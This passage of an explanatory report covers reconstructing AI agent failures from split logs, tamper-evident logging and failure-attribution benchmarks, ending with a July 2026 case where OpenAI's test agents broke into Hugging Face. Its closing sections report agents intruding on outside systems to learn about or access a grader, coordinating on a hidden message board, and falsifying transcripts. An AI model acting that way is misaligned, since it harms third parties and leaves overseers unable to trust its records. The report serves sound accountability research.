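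If the customer's agents make 12 calls a minute, they make one every 5 seconds on average. The 10-second window therefore holds two unrelated calls on average, in addition to the right one:

12 calls ÷ 60 seconds × 10 seconds = 2 unrelated calls

If calls arrive at random, the window will hold only the right call about 14% of the time. An investigator who picked a call at random from each window would be right for about 17 of the forty rejections, or about 43%.

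More accurate clocks make matching records much easier, but a busier account cancels out the improvement. The system provider may use one account for all its customers, and with fifty employers like this one, that account would make 600 calls a minute.

| Calls per minute on the account | Clocks agree to within | Window | Unrelated calls on average | Chance of no unrelated call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
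| 12 | 5 seconds | 10 seconds | 2 | 14% |
| 12 | 0.5 seconds | 1 second | 0.2 | 82% |
| 600 | 0.5 seconds | 1 second | 10 | Less than 0.01% |

These figures assume that both companies log the same moment. If the model provider logs the start of a call and the scaffold logs the end, the window must also allow for the model's response time. If responses take between 1 and 30 seconds and the clocks agree to within 5 seconds, the window grows to 39 seconds. At 12 calls a minute, that window would include about eight unrelated calls.

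Real agents also work in bursts. The manager's click at 10:02:41 releases forty emails within seconds, so all forty could fall in the same window. The investigator could still tell them apart if both R2 and R4 include the recipient's address. But the address is a tool argument, which OpenTelemetry omits by default, so an R2 that followed the defaults would not contain it.

A wrong match can do more damage than a missing one. For example, the call just before applicant 217's might concern someone whose CV really is one page long. An investigator who mistook that call for applicant 217's would see a complete CV and a sensible decision, and might conclude that the converter worked.

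A shared identifier removes the ambiguity. If toolu_01Kd3 is in both logs, the investigator can search for it and get one result, even if the account makes many calls and the clocks disagree. The system provider can also save the identifiers that the other companies return, so that one line in R2 links run-5583 to msg_01Vx8, batch-77, req-9f2c and mail-7731. The investigator can then ask each company for a specific entry.

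Companies that have not exchanged an identifier can match records using a hash of the request. A hash function turns any text into a short string of fixed length. The same text always gives the same string, and changing even one letter gives a different one. If the model provider logs the hash of each request it receives and the system provider keeps the text it sent, an investigator can hash that text and look for the result in the model provider's log. The model provider could keep its list of hashes for years after deleting the requests and the CVs in them.

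This works only if both companies hash exactly the same text. If a gateway between them changes the spacing or adds an instruction, the hashes no longer match. Identical requests also have the same hash, so a retry would look like the original unless each request includes a unique number. A hash of predictable text is also not fully private, because someone who had the employer's standard rejection letter could insert one applicant's name after another and hash each version until one matched. The unique number would prevent this too if it were random and the companies kept it secret.

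### Solozobov's comparison of six trace formats

Once the investigator has found the right trace, it may still lack the facts she needs. Solozobov (2026), in *Property-Level Reconstructability of Agent Decisions*, ran a small pilot to compare how much of an agent's decision different formats preserve. He tested six:

- Amazon's Bedrock Agents;
- LangSmith, a monitoring tool for agents;
- the tool-use format of Anthropic's Claude;
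- OpenAI's Agents SDK;
- OpenTelemetry, as used by Google's Vertex agent platform;
- MCP.

Solozobov ran one example file per format through his own program, the Decision Trace Reconstructor. The program breaks each file into pieces such as messages, tool calls and changes of state, puts them in order, and links each action to the prompt that led to it. It then rates how well the pieces document seven properties of the decision. A property counts as 1 if it is "fully fillable", 0.5 if it is "partially fillable", and 0 if it is missing or "opaque", meaning that it exists but outsiders cannot inspect it. A format's completeness is the total divided by seven.

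The table shows the ratings, with an illustration of each property from the recruitment case.

| Property | In the recruitment case | Full | Partial, missing or opaque |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | The CV text sent to the model | All except MCP | MCP partial |
| Policy basis | The three-year rule | Bedrock, LangSmith, OpenAI | Anthropic, OpenTelemetry and MCP missing |
| Operator identity | The hiring manager | All except MCP | MCP missing |
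| Authorisation envelope | The agent's permission to send rejections | All except OpenTelemetry | OpenTelemetry missing |
| Reasoning trace | The model's deliberation about applicant 217 | None | All six opaque |
| Output action | The rejection email | All six | – |
| Post-condition state | The email in her mailbox | Bedrock, Anthropic, OpenAI | MCP partial; LangSmith and OpenTelemetry missing |

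MCP scores 3 out of 7, or 42.9%. It has two full ratings, for the authorisation envelope and the output action, and two partial ratings, for the inputs and the post-condition state, which count as half each. OpenTelemetry has the same score but different gaps, because it has three full ratings and no partial ones. LangSmith and Anthropic score 71.4%, and Bedrock and OpenAI score 85.7%, the most any format can get while the reasoning stays opaque.

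For comparison, Solozobov also scored his own design for recording agent evidence (85.7%) and a reconstruction, based on public reports, of the July 2025 Replit database deletion (42.9%).

The pilot cannot show which company's format is best. The program's developers wrote its example files by hand, with invented identifiers and times, to show that it could read each format. A property may be missing because the format has no place for it, the program failed to recognise it, or the developers left it out of the example. For instance, Bedrock gets full marks for policy basis because its example includes a rule called "refund-policy-v3". Without that item, its score would fall from 85.7% to 71.4%.

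The pilot also cannot show how much traces in the same format differ, because it used only one example per format. Solozobov writes that real systems might score higher if their developers record more, or lower if they remove sensitive data. He was the only annotator, so while anyone can check his arithmetic with the files he published, nobody else judged whether the ratings make sense. He plans a larger study with two annotators and 20 to 50 real traces per format. The MCP result is also out of date in one respect, because the program's April release came before the protocol dropped its sessions.

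Two of the results probably hold more widely. All six formats preserved the output action, which is unsurprising because a trace of a tool call could hardly omit the call itself. The opaque reasoning fits the providers' documentation, which shows that they withhold the raw text. But the pilot examined each format separately, so even a score of 85.7% does not show whether an investigator could connect that trace to another company's log.

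### Logs that reveal tampering

The investigator must also decide whether to trust the records she has matched, since the companies that wrote them may be at fault. Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, distinguish four levels of protection:

- **None:** someone with access can change an entry without leaving a sign.
- **Append-only:** the system accepts new entries but does not let anyone delete or reorder old ones.
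- **Hash-chained:** each entry includes a hash of the one before it, so a change to one entry breaks the link to the next.
- **Signed:** the company signs entries or batches with a secret key, and outsiders can check the signature with a matching public key.

Suppose step 3 of the agent trace reads "pages out: 1" and an employee of the system provider changes it to "pages out: 2". The hash of step 3 no longer matches the one stored in step 4. To hide the change, the employee would have to replace the hash stored in step 4, which changes the hash of step 4, and so on to the end of the log. A company that controls the whole log can do this in seconds. If it also holds the signing key, it can sign the new version.

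Giving another party a copy of the hash prevents this. If the system provider sent the employer the latest hash every hour, the employer could prove any later change to the records that hash covers. The hash takes up only a few dozen bytes and does not reveal the CVs.

Such protection seems to be rare, since only two of the approaches that Nian and colleagues surveyed had any form of it. Their results for Aegis, a software layer between an agent and its tools, suggest that speed is not a good reason to leave it out. Aegis checks each tool call against the company's rules before it runs, then allows it, blocks it or holds it for a person to approve. It records the tool's name, the full arguments, the output, the time and the decision in a hash-chained, signed log.

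Over 1,000 consecutive tool calls, Aegis added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds, and 99% of the delays were at most 23.1 milliseconds. Users would not notice this, because a model typically takes 1 to 30 seconds to answer. Aegis also blocked all 48 attacks in a prepared test set and wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. The tests do not show how the log would hold up in a dispute between companies, and Nian and colleagues note that Aegis records who made a call more reliably than it records the full chain of delegation behind the call.

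In the recruitment case, Aegis would have recorded the text of the rejection email, the wait for approval and the manager's decision, but not the converter dropping page two, because that happened before any tool call. A signature shows that a record has not changed since the company signed it, not that the record was correct or complete at that moment. For example, the system provider could sign "no payroll experience listed" at 09:14:09, and the signature would still be valid years later.

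Two companies' logs can also disagree even when both are signed. After a retry, R2 might show one email and R4 two, though both records have valid signatures. The mail service could help by signing and returning a receipt when it accepts a message, with req-9f2c, the trace ID and a hash of the email. If the scaffold saved that receipt in R2, the system provider would hold evidence it could not have forged, which an investigator could still use after the mail service had deleted R4.

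## Diagnosis from incomplete records: models and experiments

Even records that are signed and match one another may leave out a fact an investigator needs to determine what went wrong. Researchers have worked out in theory which facts a verdict depends on. They have also tested how often language models can find the fault in a failed run from its logs. The models often missed the exact step where the run went wrong, even when the log was complete.

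### When a missing field rules out a verdict

Nian and colleagues, who also proposed the four levels of log protection, write the result of a complete audit as a verdict with five parts:

V = (s, c, ν, r, σ)

| Part | Question | For applicant 217 |
|---|---|---|
| Action (s) | What happened? | The agent sent her a rejection email at 10:02:44 |
| Context (c) | In what circumstances? | As one of forty, after a 48-minute wait for approval |
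| Compliance (ν) | Did the action follow a stated rule? | Yes or no, for example for a rule that a hiring manager must approve every rejection |
| Responsibility (r) | Who was behind it? | The chain from the mail service back through the agent to the hiring manager |
| Integrity (σ) | What protects the record? | For example, a signature on the agent trace |

A log entry may contain too little detail to be useful. Nian and colleagues give the example of a log that records a database call but not the query or the data returned. Logs can also omit context. In another of their examples, a policy check blocks an agent's email, the agent rewrites it, and a person approves the second version. If the log contains only the final email, an auditor cannot tell whether the agent sent it normally or got around the check. If a log shows no approval, it is also unclear whether nobody approved the action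 or nobody recorded the approval.

Their Proposition 1 concerns compliance with rules that a program can check, such as a rule that a certain tool requires prior approval. Checking the record against such a rule can show that the agent complied, show that it violated the rule, or leave the question unsettled. According to the proposition, the question always remains unsettled if a field that the rule depends on is missing from the entries for every relevant step.

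The proof is short. To decide the rule, an auditor needs every required field to appear somewhere in the evidence:

required fields ⊆ fields recorded for step 1 ∪ fields recorded for step 2 ∪ …

A field missing from every step is also missing from their union, so the condition fails. Nian and colleagues say this is not a deep result, but it means a company cannot make up for a missing field by logging more events.

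Suppose the employer requires a hiring manager to approve each rejection before the email goes out, and R3 records the approval click at 10:02:41 but not the user who made it. R2 may contain thousands of events from 260 applications, and R4 the exact time of every email, but the user's identity is in neither record. Neither the employer nor applicant 217 can therefore prove whether a hiring manager approved the rejection.

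A real investigator could also ask the staff, or check who was logged in to the HR system at 10:02. This is consistent with the proposition, because a login record with the manager's name is another record that contains the missing field. How much the result matters in practice therefore depends on how many other records she can get.

Some rules can be checked with very little data. To check a ban on sending rejections before 9 a.m., she would need only the times in R4. A company could use the proposition in advance by listing the rules it may have to prove it followed, then checking that some log has a field for each piece of data needed to check them.

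The proposition deals with missing fields, but a wrong field can do more damage. To check Monday's three-year rule, an auditor needs each applicant's payroll experience. R1 and R2 both seem to supply this, since the CV text shows no payroll experience. The check would wrongly return "complied" for all forty rejections.

Nian and colleagues have not yet carried out a complete audit of this kind on a deployed system. Their method also excludes rules that call for judgement, such as a ban on disclosing anything that could identify a customer.

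### Every field, but no match

Two companies can together hold every field that a rule requires and still be unable to apply the rule. Nian and colleagues do not prove this, but it is a reasonable inference from their model. They assume that the investigator already knows which steps each log entry describes, but when different companies wrote the entries, she has to establish this first.

Suppose R3 does name the hiring manager, along with the time and "40 rejections", but does not list the recipients. The mail service's log shows that 41 people received a rejection within a minute of her click. Together, the two logs contain the approver, the time of approval, the recipients and the times of sending, which is everything the rule depends on. One email apparently went out without approval. But batch-77 appears only in the employer's log and req-9f2c only in the mail service's, so nobody can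 tell which email it was. Nobody can determine whether applicant 217's rejection was approved, and the chance that hers was the extra one is 1 in 41.

If the mail service had recorded "batch-77" beside each approved email, the investigator would find the one without it in seconds. She might also match the records without an identifier if the log showed exactly forty emails and no other batch that morning, and most people would accept that match.

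Nian and colleagues list the general version of this problem as open. They ask how several parties, each with a partial trace, could reach a joint verdict without any of them holding the whole record.

### Tracing an agent with a planted marker

Outside parties often do not even know whose agent harmed them. The model provider sees only the calls and the account behind them, while the affected party sees only what the agent did. Chocron and colleagues call this the observability gap and illustrate it with the July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

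Their solution is to put something searchable where both sides can see it. It works in four steps when the agent's operator is not trying to hide:

1. An authority, such as the police or a platform's abuse team, places a distinctive marker where the agent will read it. This could be the reference code "RMA-7T4Q19" in a support message.
2. The authority notes when the agent reads the marker.
3. It sends the marker and a narrow time window to the model providers that might be involved.
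4. Each provider searches the model inputs from that window and looks up the account behind any match.

The search runs inside the provider, so the authority never sees other customers' sessions. Operators do not have to register their agents beforehand.

In tests, Chocron and colleagues recovered every code they had planted in a conversation and every random identifier they had planted in a test website's responses. Getting such a marker to the model is harder than recovering it. A browsing agent may strip text from a page, a voice agent may mishear a code, and an agent with a long history may replace old messages with a summary. When a language model first extracted the content of web pages, the most durable visible markers still got through more than 60% of the time.

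When exact wording is unlikely to survive, they propose markers based on meaning, such as a caller's mood combined with a topic and a way of speaking. Each trait is common, so the authority secretly picks several from a prepared list. A classifier at the model provider then looks for sessions that contain enough of them. The table shows the results with five planted traits.

| Type of session | Traits needed for a match | Marked sessions found | Unmarked sessions wrongly matched |
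|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 3 of 5 | 96.4% | 1.5% |
| Web pages | 4 of 5 | 96.9% | 10.6% |
| Hacking exercises | 4 of 5 | 96.4% | 3.6% |

False matches seriously limit the search. If 1,000 unrelated sessions were active in the window, it would wrongly return about 15 if they were conversations, or 106 if they were web sessions. Requiring all five traits on web pages cut the false matches to 2.0% but found only 86.3% of the marked pages. Chocron and colleagues intend the result as a ranked list for someone to review. That seems right, because suspending every account on the list would punish many innocent customers.

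The accuracy figures are also somewhat uncertain. The conversations were synthetic, and the false-match rate for hacking exercises was estimated from 150 sessions. The marked web pages and hacking sessions were longer than the unmarked ones, which may have given the classifier more evidence.

Searching for exact text takes little compute. In a benchmark with 2,000 to 13,000 sessions, search time grew in proportion to the number of sessions. Search time depends on how many sessions fall in the window, not on the size of the whole log, and a provider can split the work among many machines. A large provider may still have far more than 13,000 sessions to search.

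The method works only if the agent uses a hosted model and the provider cooperates and keeps inputs linked to accounts. Under zero data retention, there would be no text to search. The authority also has to get a marker to the agent while it is still running, so the method cannot trace an agent that sent one email and stopped before then.

Applicant 217 may not need a new marker, however. Chocron and colleagues accept any long enough piece of the agent's input as a marker if it is unique within the window, and her CV probably contains several. An authority could ask the model provider to search Tuesday morning's inputs for a sentence from page one, which would find R1 without any shared identifier. If a search for a sentence from page two then found no match, that would point almost directly to the converter. Chocron and colleagues did not test this use, and it would work only until the provider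 deleted the text. It would also lead to the system provider's account rather than the employer's.

### Finding the fault in a complete trace

Once investigators have the right trace, they have to find the step that caused the failure. Researchers call this failure attribution, and many test their methods on Who&When, a collection of 184 failures from 127 systems in which several AI agents work together. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) defines the step at fault as the earliest one whose correction would have turned failure into success. In the recruitment case, that would be the file conversion, if the trace includes it.

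Methods receive one score for naming the right agent and another for naming the right step. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) points out that the agent score is coarser. An agent usually takes several steps, so a method can choose the wrong step and still name the right agent.

Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4o look for the mistake in each log in three ways: reading the whole log at once, reading it one step at a time, and repeatedly choosing which half contained the mistake. The best method for identifying the agent at fault was right 53.5% of the time, and the best for identifying the step was right 14.2% of the time. These figures are averaged over two kinds of system and over tests with and without the correct answer to the task. Random guessing would average about 21% for the agent and 12% for the step, so GPT-4o was barely better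 than chance at finding the step. On the longest logs, of 93 to 130 steps, step accuracy fell to nearly zero.

People find the work hard too. Three experts spent 84 hours labelling the failures, or about 27 minutes on each. They were unsure of 15% to 30% of their labels before they discussed them.

GPT-4o dates from 2024, and methods have improved since. *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a method in which one program turns the trace into a graph of which steps influenced which others, and a second explores the graph while checking it against the log. The paper reports that this raised step accuracy on the shorter Who&When logs from 46.4% to 55.2% with the underlying model unchanged. The gain suggests that how a company organises its logs could matter to an investigator almost as much as the tool used to read them.

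Small specialised models also do well. *StepFinder* (2026) describes a model built to process sequences of steps. It beat methods based on language models on both parts of Who&When, and on the longer logs it more than tripled the accuracy of the step-by-step method. *ASCon* (2026) tested another trained model on a different test and reports 81.6% accuracy in identifying the responsible agent and 63.9% in identifying the step.

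Long runs remain much harder. *LongRCA Bench* (2026) contains 1,140 complete logs of long failed runs, in which an early mistake can carry through many later actions and checks. The best of five existing methods found the exact step where the mistake occurred in 13.2% of the logs. A new method, which summarises the log in segments and then looks up likely steps, found it in 24.1%.

| Test | Method | Right agent or role | Right step |
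|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, up to 10 steps | Random guessing | 29.1% | 19.1% |
| Who&When, up to 10 steps | Best results of Zhang and colleagues | 51.1% | 16.6% |
| Who&When, up to 10 steps | Adaptive influence graphs | – | 55.2% |
| Who&When, 5 to 130 steps | Random guessing | 12.0% | 4.2% |
| Who&When, 5 to 130 steps | Best results of Zhang and colleagues | 53.4% | 8.8% |
| *LongRCA Bench* | Best existing method | – | 13.2% |
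| *LongRCA Bench* | New method | 51.1% | 24.1% |
| Main test in *ASCon* | ASCon | 81.6% | 63.9% |

The Who&When figures in the table are for methods that were not given the correct answer to the task, since it is usually not available after a real incident. The tests differ too much to rank the methods against each other.

The method in *AgentTrace* (2026) scored much higher, ranking the true cause first in about 95% of its scenarios. But the scenarios were synthetic, each with a single cause, and the benchmark assumes accurate logs, which the paper acknowledges a company may not have.

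An investigator may not need the exact step. On the longer Who&When logs, GPT-4o came within five steps of the labelled mistake 43% of the time when given the whole log at once, which would considerably narrow a search through a hundred steps. All three of Zhang and colleagues' methods also identified the agent that caused the most failures overall, even though they were often wrong about individual runs. The forty rejections share one fault, so a mediocre tool might do better on all forty traces together than on applicant 217's alone. Combining the traces would not help if the tool made the same error on each one, for instance if it always attributed the failure to the model when the model had made a sensible decision about a truncated CV.

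These tests also skip the step of detecting a failure, since every log in them comes from a run already known to have failed. The traces of the forty rejections, by contrast, look like those of successful runs.

### Disagreement about the cause

The accuracy figures depend on human-assigned labels, some of which are doubtful. *AgentRx* (2026) discusses a Who&When log labeled with step 3 as the cause of the failure. At that step, a browsing agent could not open some documents. The system recovered, so *AgentRx* argues that this problem cannot have caused the failure.

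*Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) tests annotators' labels of which step caused an agent's failure. It restarts the agent many times from each step of its own failed run and measures how often the agent then succeeds. If the chance of success drops sharply at a step, that step is probably the cause. For 66% of the labelled steps, the chance did not change. Scoring a diagnostic method by its agreement with the labels may therefore sometimes penalize correct answers and reward a method that has learned to copy the annotators' mistakes.

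Restarting an agent with one condition changed is close to what accident investigators would like to do. If the model version was still available, the system provider in the recruitment case could restart the run just before the file conversion, this time with a working converter, and would see the decision change.

A failure often has no single cause. *AgentTrace* attributes 12 of its method's 28 misses to scenarios with several plausible causes. The forty rejections had at least two. A working converter would have prevented them, and an approval screen that showed the hiring manager the original CVs might have too. Under Zhang and colleagues' definition, the converter is at fault because it came first, but an employment tribunal might care more about the person who approved all forty with one click.

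### When part of the trace is missing

*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) measures how losing part of a real trace affects failure diagnosis. Its benchmark, TraceElephant, records each agent's inputs and outputs. With the full trace, a language model identified the agent at fault 62% of the time and the step at fault 28% of the time. Without the inputs and metadata, the same method scored 51% and 16%. *TelemetrySuffBench* (2026) cites a gain of up to 76.5% from full traces. This seems to be a relative figure, since an increase from 16% to 28% is 12 percentage points, or about 75%.

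The explanation in *Seeing the Whole Elephant* fits the recruitment case closely. Inputs let an investigator distinguish an agent that reasoned badly from one that received incomplete or altered information. With only the model's outputs in R2, the investigator might well suspect the model instead of the converter. OpenTelemetry doesn't record inputs by default, so a system provider that wants its failures to be explainable has to turn on input recording.

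*Bounded Sovereignty and the Control Tax* (Lim, 2026) also reports that diagnosis succeeded more often when logs were more complete. In its simulation of payment disputes, the success rate was 0% for failures without input and output logs, 37% with partial logs and 79% with complete ones. However, the data are wholly synthetic, and the simulation's own rules determined what counted as enough evidence.

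In the extreme case, every log is gone and only the agents' text survives, perhaps because someone pasted it into a report. *When Only the Final Text Survives* (Nian, Cao and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method for this case called implicit execution tracing. Each agent has a secret key that slightly shifts its choice of words. A reader would not notice the pattern, but an auditor with a register of the keys can test each stretch of text against every key and see which fits best.

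In tests on text written by groups of four to six agents, the key-based method assigned 81.8% to 86.7% of the tokens to the right agent, compared with 17% to 25% for random guessing. A statistical method that uses no keys and compares each passage with a sample of each agent's style is a fairer baseline. It scored 72.9% to 76.6%, so the keys added 5 to 12 percentage points.

Knowing who wrote a passage does not establish who caused a failure. In a separate experiment, Nian, Cao and colleagues removed the agents' names from Who&When logs, used the keys to restore them as far as possible, and asked a language model which agent was at fault. The model was right in 21.51% to 24.45% of cases, depending on how it read the log. Without the keys, it was right in at most 4.17%, because every agent had the same name and the model could hardly identify any of them.

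The keys restored some of the lost names, but the diagnosis scored 21.51% to 24.45%, no better than picking an agent at random. The experiment mainly used the shorter Who&When logs, on which Zhang and colleagues put random guessing at 29.1%. Across all 184 logs, guessing would be right about 24% of the time.

The method also requires every agent to use a registered key while it writes, so the companies must agree to it before anything goes wrong. Heavy rewriting weakens the signal. In the recruitment case, investigators could use the keys to confirm that the agent wrote the rejection email, which nobody disputes, but not to recover a fact that no one recorded, such as the number of pages that went into the converter.

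## The Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026: joining two investigations

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing internally reached the systems of Hugging Face, a model-sharing platform. Hugging Face's record of the intrusion covers 9 to 13 July, and OpenAI says the break-in to Hugging Face's live systems took place from 11 to 13 July.

For a week after AI agents attacked Hugging Face, neither Hugging Face nor OpenAI knew that the agents were OpenAI's. OpenAI ran the models, built the agents and used them, so it was the model provider, system provider and deployer. It held everything from the agents' instructions to the raw reasoning that it withholds from customers. The records were split between OpenAI and outside parties, which was enough to keep the two investigations separate.

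### Who held the evidence

| Holder | Evidence | What it could show | What it could not show |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Transcripts with full reasoning, the agents' messages to each other, security logs | What each agent did, and its stated reasons | The full effects inside Hugging Face |
| Hugging Face | Logs of its own platform | Which systems and credentials the intruder reached | Whose agents they were, or why they came |
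| A customer of Modal, a cloud computing company | The agents' action logs in a sandbox (an isolated environment for running code) | The commands the agents ran from there | The task behind the commands |
| A company that OpenAI calls "Organization 1" | A user's account where the agents stored files | Stolen credentials and other material | Who had put them there |
| HiddenLayer, a security firm | Copies of files the agents left in public | Tools and results from part of the attack | Most of the attack |

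The agents used the sandbox as a base for the attack. Modal's technology chief told Reuters that the customer had left the sandbox open to anyone on the internet, and that the agents did not break into Modal's own platform (Khaleej Times' *How OpenAI's rogue agent compromised a customer at a second tech firm* (2026)). A business with no connection to OpenAI's evaluation therefore held one of the most useful logs of it. OpenAI said at the time that its agents had got into four accounts at four services, so others probably held records too.

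HiddenLayer's copies exist by chance. SC Media's *Dead drops in public* explains that the firm's monitoring system detected two public Hugging Face repositories where the agents were storing material, and automatically listed 544 items and retrieved 510 of them. The agents had uploaded the items within about eight and a half hours, during an attack that lasted about 108 hours.

### How the two inquiries met

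Hugging Face cut the agents off on 13 July and disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. By then the company had a record of more than 17,000 events and had reported it to law enforcement. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributes the attack to autonomous AI agents but does not identify the model they used, which might have been a commercial model with its safeguards circumvented or an open-weight model with no restrictions.

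OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July. According to OpenAI's August technical report, the company did so as a customer, to find out whether the intrusion had affected its own data.

The inquiry that identified the Hugging Face intruder began on 19 July, when a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity around Artifactory, a server from which its agents fetched software packages. Staff traced the activity to a run of ExploitGym, the cybersecurity benchmark in the evaluation, but nothing yet connected it to Hugging Face. The alert concerned a later attack by agents on OpenAI's own infrastructure, which OpenAI says did not contribute to the Hugging Face intrusion.

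OpenAI's staff then found that an earlier ExploitGym run had used a file stored publicly at Organization 1. That led them to a single user's account, where the agents had kept files from 9 to 13 July. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among files saved from the account and contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of the credentials while responding to the intrusion into its systems. Willison's favourite detail, he writes in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026), is that OpenAI discovered its responsibility by asking another company to revoke some credentials.

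Hugging Face then reported two more matches from its investigation, the hostname (network name) of OpenAI's Artifactory server and the same account at Organization 1. OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July.

The three matches were not equally strong. Credentials are usually long random strings, so two unrelated investigations are unlikely to find the same ones by coincidence. But the agents also used credentials that other people had accidentally exposed on the internet, where a second intruder could have found them. A shared credential is therefore strong evidence, but not proof, that two investigations concern the same intruder. OpenAI concludes only that the match made it possible that both companies were investigating one incident.

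The hostname was the only match that pointed to OpenAI by name. OpenAI hosted the server for its own research, and an unrelated attacker would have had little reason to use it or know about it. But a hostname in a log could be misleading on its own, because an intruder can mention any server. It is unclear when Hugging Face first noticed the name.

OpenAI had linked an account at Organization 1 to its agents, and Hugging Face had linked the same account to the intruder. The account's credential had leaked, so somebody else could have used it. But the two cases were almost certainly related, because otherwise another intruder would have had to use the same account, steal the same credentials and leave the name of OpenAI's server behind, all in the same week.

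The records could be joined because the attack happened to leave distinctive strings in both sets. None of them was a correlation identifier. Such identifiers depend on cooperation, and an agent breaking into a system has no reason to send one. The agents also worked partly through the Modal customer's sandbox, so the traffic did not always lead directly back to OpenAI.

OpenAI had earlier chances to notice the problem. On 27 June, its staff linked suspicious network activity to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using Artifactory to leave messages for each other, but decided they did not need to stop it. On 5 July, they found that someone or something had taken over the server with administrator rights. OpenAI had the complete record, but this did not help until someone had a reason to read it. OpenAI writes that its incident leaders did not yet understand the significance of the messages,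 and concedes that some early signals could have led to a faster response.

Reuters reported in July that OpenAI had not noticed its agents' behaviour until well after the threat was over. OpenAI replied that the story contained inaccuracies but did not name them. OpenAI's own report now gives 19 July as the date of the alert that started its response, six days after Hugging Face had cut the agents off.

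### What Hugging Face could reconstruct

Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* replays 17,613 actions, grouped into about 6,280 clusters. The actions run from 02:28 UTC on 9 July to 13 July. The early ones took place in the sandbox, which is why Hugging Face's timeline starts two days before the date OpenAI gives for the break-in to live systems.

Hugging Face drew on its own logs and on the agents' logs from the sandbox. It used language models to put the events in order, list the credentials involved and separate real damage from decoys. Safeguards on commercial models blocked this work because they could not distinguish an investigator submitting attack commands from an attacker. The company instead ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own servers. It says the analysis took hours instead of days. Running the model locally also kept the stolen credentials in the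 logs from leaving the company's systems.

The resulting account describes in detail what the intruder did. It could not show how many agents were involved, because a thousand commands from one agent may look the same as one command from each of a thousand agents. It also did not include the agents' task or reasoning. The victim therefore faced the observability gap that Chocron and colleagues described.

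Once OpenAI had come forward, Hugging Face could guess at the agent's motive. *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the company as saying that, as far as it could infer, the agent wanted to steal the solutions to its test. Adrien Carreira, who helped write the reconstruction, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" but was exploring what it could do, fairly cautiously. Both are reasonable interpretations of the actions, but the agents' transcripts gave a more complicated account.

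### Six days at OpenAI

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, had access to the agents' reasoning, which Hugging Face did not. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and Ryan Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits between 29 July and 16 August.

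OpenAI set the period the investigators could examine, 26 June to 13 July, and almost everything they read dated from 7 July or later. The investigators and OpenAI agreed on seven questions, including which models took part, what the agents' reasoning was, and whether the agents collaborated or hid their actions. The agreement excluded earlier incidents in training, the later attack on OpenAI's own infrastructure, and the quality of OpenAI's safeguards and response.

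Their two main sources were a copy of the improvised message board where the agents had left each other more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 1,300 transcripts, each covering one agent's actions and reasoning.

The investigators also used the message board to check whether the transcripts were complete. OpenAI had first supplied about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. The investigators drew 100 messages at random from the board and looked for the agents that had written them. Fifteen concerned the attack, and the investigators matched only three of those to agents. OpenAI repeated the test with about 300 messages and concluded that the original transcripts covered roughly 30% of the activity.

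OpenAI then used a simpler rule, selecting transcripts that mentioned the board, and provided 1,196 of them. In a new sample of 100 messages, the investigators traced 93 to the exact action that produced them and believed they had found who wrote six more. With only the first set, they might never have known that most of the evidence was missing.

About 1,200 agents used the board, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had impossible tasks. They believed that an automated grader would read their transcripts and fail them for cheating, and they hoped to find out at Hugging Face how the grader worked. According to Wijk and colleagues, learning this mattered more to the agents than stealing solutions.

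The evidence for this comes from 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour:

| Motive | Agents that expressed it | Agents for which it was the main motive |
|---|---|---|
| Learning about the grader or gaining access to it | 97 | About 60 |
| Finding solutions or records of other agents' attempts | 89 | About 30 |

Hugging Face's inference was therefore partly right, but none of its logs could have shown that the grader the agents feared, one that checked transcripts for cheating, did not exist at OpenAI. The agents had also already worked out answers that would have earned a perfect score.

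The finding on motive is uncertain. A language model classified the agents' reasoning, and the investigators had no time to check the classifications closely. They also found the two motives hard to separate, and an agent's stated reason may differ from the true cause of its action. OpenAI, which had the same transcripts, still describes the agents as looking for solutions.

At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, many of the agents stopped at once, including all the main coordinators of the attack. The three investigators suspect that an outside process ended them, but do not know which one. The answer might well be in OpenAI's system logs, but the investigators could not search OpenAI's infrastructure themselves and had to request each dataset.

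OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from their report. It limited verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning to thirty, down from more than a hundred in the private version, and removed some figures and details of how it had trained the main model. The report's opening statement says that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions. That statement is valuable because readers have no other way to judge the cuts.

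### Separate records as a check on false ones

Agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues examined. All the cases the researchers found were obvious tests. They looked for subtler falsifications and found none, but could not rule them out because a good enough falsification would leave no sign in the transcript.

OpenAI states that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders or monitors use. This is hard to reconcile with the 7% unless those logs differ from the transcripts OpenAI gave the investigators. Wijk and colleagues guess that a grader checking for cheating would have read the same kind of transcript they did.

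Signed or hash-chained logs would not have solved this problem, because these entries were false when they were written. But a record held by another party can expose a false entry. If a transcript showed an agent reading a public web page at 16:00, when it actually sent a command to a Hugging Face server, Hugging Face's log would still contain the command. An investigator who compared the two would have reason to distrust the transcript. In the recruitment case, the mail service's record would also contradict an agent trace that showed no rejection email to applicant 217.

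At one point in the inquiry, the two companies' records corroborated each other. Hugging Face reported that it had cut off access on 13 July, and the transcripts show agents finding around then that their credentials no longer worked. One agent attributed an error to an overloaded service and decided to wait.

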